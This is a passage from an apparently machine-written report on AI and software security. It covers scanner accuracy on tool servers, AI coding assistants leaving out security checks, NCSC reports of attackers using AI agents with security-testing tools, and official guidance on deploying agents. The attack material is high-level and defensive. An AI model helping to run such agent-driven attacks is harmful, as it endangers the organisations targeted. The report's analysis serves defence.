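| Running a caller's text as a command | 7 |

The scanner did well when the fault was visible in a line or two, but badly when the answer depended on what happened elsewhere in the program. For example, a function that runs commands is dangerous if untrusted text can reach it, but harmless if it only ever receives a fixed phrase. A reviewer would read six alerts of this type for every real fault, and would need to understand the code to tell which one was real. This kind of automation therefore replaces some of the work of searching for faults but adds the work of judging alerts.

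The most common serious alert was for network access without a login, which was flagged on 9.57% of the servers. Adjusting for the measured rate of false alarms lowers this to about 6.8%. This is consistent with an unsafe starting command, although the scan cannot show which servers' authors used it.

The scanner also missed some faults. Kraishan checked 120 files without alerts and found real problems in two. The collection held almost 249,000 files, so if those 120 were typical, the scanner missed problems in about 4,000. By comparison, it raised 4,719 alerts in total, many of them false. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the plausible range runs from about 1,200 files to more than 14,000. One person did all the labelling, which adds uncertainty.

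Even a correct review can go out of date. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, about half had changed their description, software packages or network address. About 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name, and the protocol does not notify existing users when this happens. If the insurer approved an assessor-booking tool in March, its requests could be going to an unfamiliar computer by June. The registry does not record what each tool does, so nobody can detect a change in function from the registry alone.

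### AI assistants that write and check code

AI assistants could reduce the need for experts or create more work for them. The engineers in Bappy's study used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. It usually produced code that worked but left out protections the engineers hadn't asked for. In one session it wrote a function for updating a user's profile that took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile, much the same flaw as in the insurer's lookup tool. The engineer in that session spotted the problem at once, but others were satisfied with code that still had weaknesses.

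The second engineer who caught a problem found it by asking the assistant whether any security concerns remained. Its answer included the risk that someone could overwhelm the service with requests, which he said he had not thought of. The assistant mentioned this risk only after he asked. If it added a permission check by default, engineers who never think about security would benefit too. Some participants had built their own substitutes for safer defaults, such as standard prompts that list security requirements, without help from their employers.

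In a pilot called Project DROMOS, NCSC used advanced AI models to search UK government code for faults and found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The summary does not give the number that were real, so the result cannot be compared with Kraishan's. An NCSC director said that AI was "democratizing" security testing within government (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*). If so, people without specialist training can now do some of an expert's work.

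### AI-assisted attacks

Attackers need less expertise as well. On 24 November 2026, NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining legitimate security-testing software, such as Artex, with cheap models. These systems search exhaustively and learn from failed attempts. NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

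Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists typical targets, including default or leaked passwords and mistakes in companies' server configuration files. The article also cites a count of 8,105 machines running such tools. Some of these may belong to honest testers, since the tools were made for testing.

Faster attackers make even old faults more dangerous. Suppose attackers find an open port at random, on average once every 100 days. If an engineer opens a port for ten days, the chance that an attacker finds it is about 10%. If cheap agents shorten the average to five days, the chance rises to about 86%. These rates are invented, but they show why a brief mistake that was usually harmless a few years ago may no longer be, and why a yearly security review would come too late.

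NCSC's eight recommendations are mostly ordinary security work. They include keeping a list of everything reachable from the internet, closing what does not need to be open, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting decoys that no legitimate user would touch. Error messages should reveal nothing that helps an attacker. None of this requires knowing how a model works. The report therefore supports the view that basic security is missing more often than combined expertise in security and machine learning, although it covers computer systems in general.

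Defenders cannot simply copy attackers' methods. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, NCSC's David Chismon says the obstacle to defenders using agents is mainly organisational. An attacker loses little if an agent breaks something, but a defender's agent that closed the insurer's claims website by mistake would harm customers. Chismon suggests automating the least risky actions first, such as advising a human. In December 2026, NCSC followed its report with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

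### Official guidance and its effect

Official guidance, including *Deploying AI Systems Securely* by NSA and its partners, puts much of the responsibility on deployers. In May 2026, NCSC summarised new advice on AI agents, written with agencies in four other countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* explains that a company should decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. These decisions help prevent models from being deployed with nobody responsible for securing them. NCSC adds that an agent is not ready if the company cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

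The advice draws on ETSI's European standard, EN 304 223. For the insurer's assistant, it would mean:

- access to one customer's claim at a time, and only while the conversation lasts;
- temporary passwords for its tools instead of permanent ones;
- safe settings from the start, and a check on every outside component;
- a written analysis of how someone might misuse the payment tool, and a plan for what to do if they succeed.

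NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting AI-assisted attacks.

Following such guidance requires some of the expertise that is in short supply. A company where nobody understands prompt injection could complete the analysis of the payment tool and leave out the plumber's estimate. Nobody appears to have compared the number of faults in deployments that follow these documents and in those that do not. The existing figures measure uptake. For example, techUK reports that certificates under Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for basic security, rose by almost 20% in a year. The companies that sign up may already have been more careful than others.

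In the 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked a shared hub of tools and guidance as the most cost-effective measure, followed by standards for the most demanding kind of red teaming. The ranking reflects their opinions rather than measured effects.

Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and security audits to AI companies and governments. Two of them co-founded it and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes software for monitoring agents. RAND, a research organisation where several other authors work, arranged a review by people with no financial stake. The reviewers first read the authors' disclosure of these interests and considered whether the method could have favoured the companies. The free hub, which ranked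 first, is less obviously a product for either company than the red-teaming standards, which ranked second, so its ranking is easier to trust.

A hub would mainly help people who already know that they need advice. The insurer's engineer ran Qdrant's quick-start command even though a warning appeared directly beneath it, and many operators did not act on MongoDB's new documentation. The hub might achieve more if it gave makers tested settings to build into their products, because operators would then benefit without visiting it.
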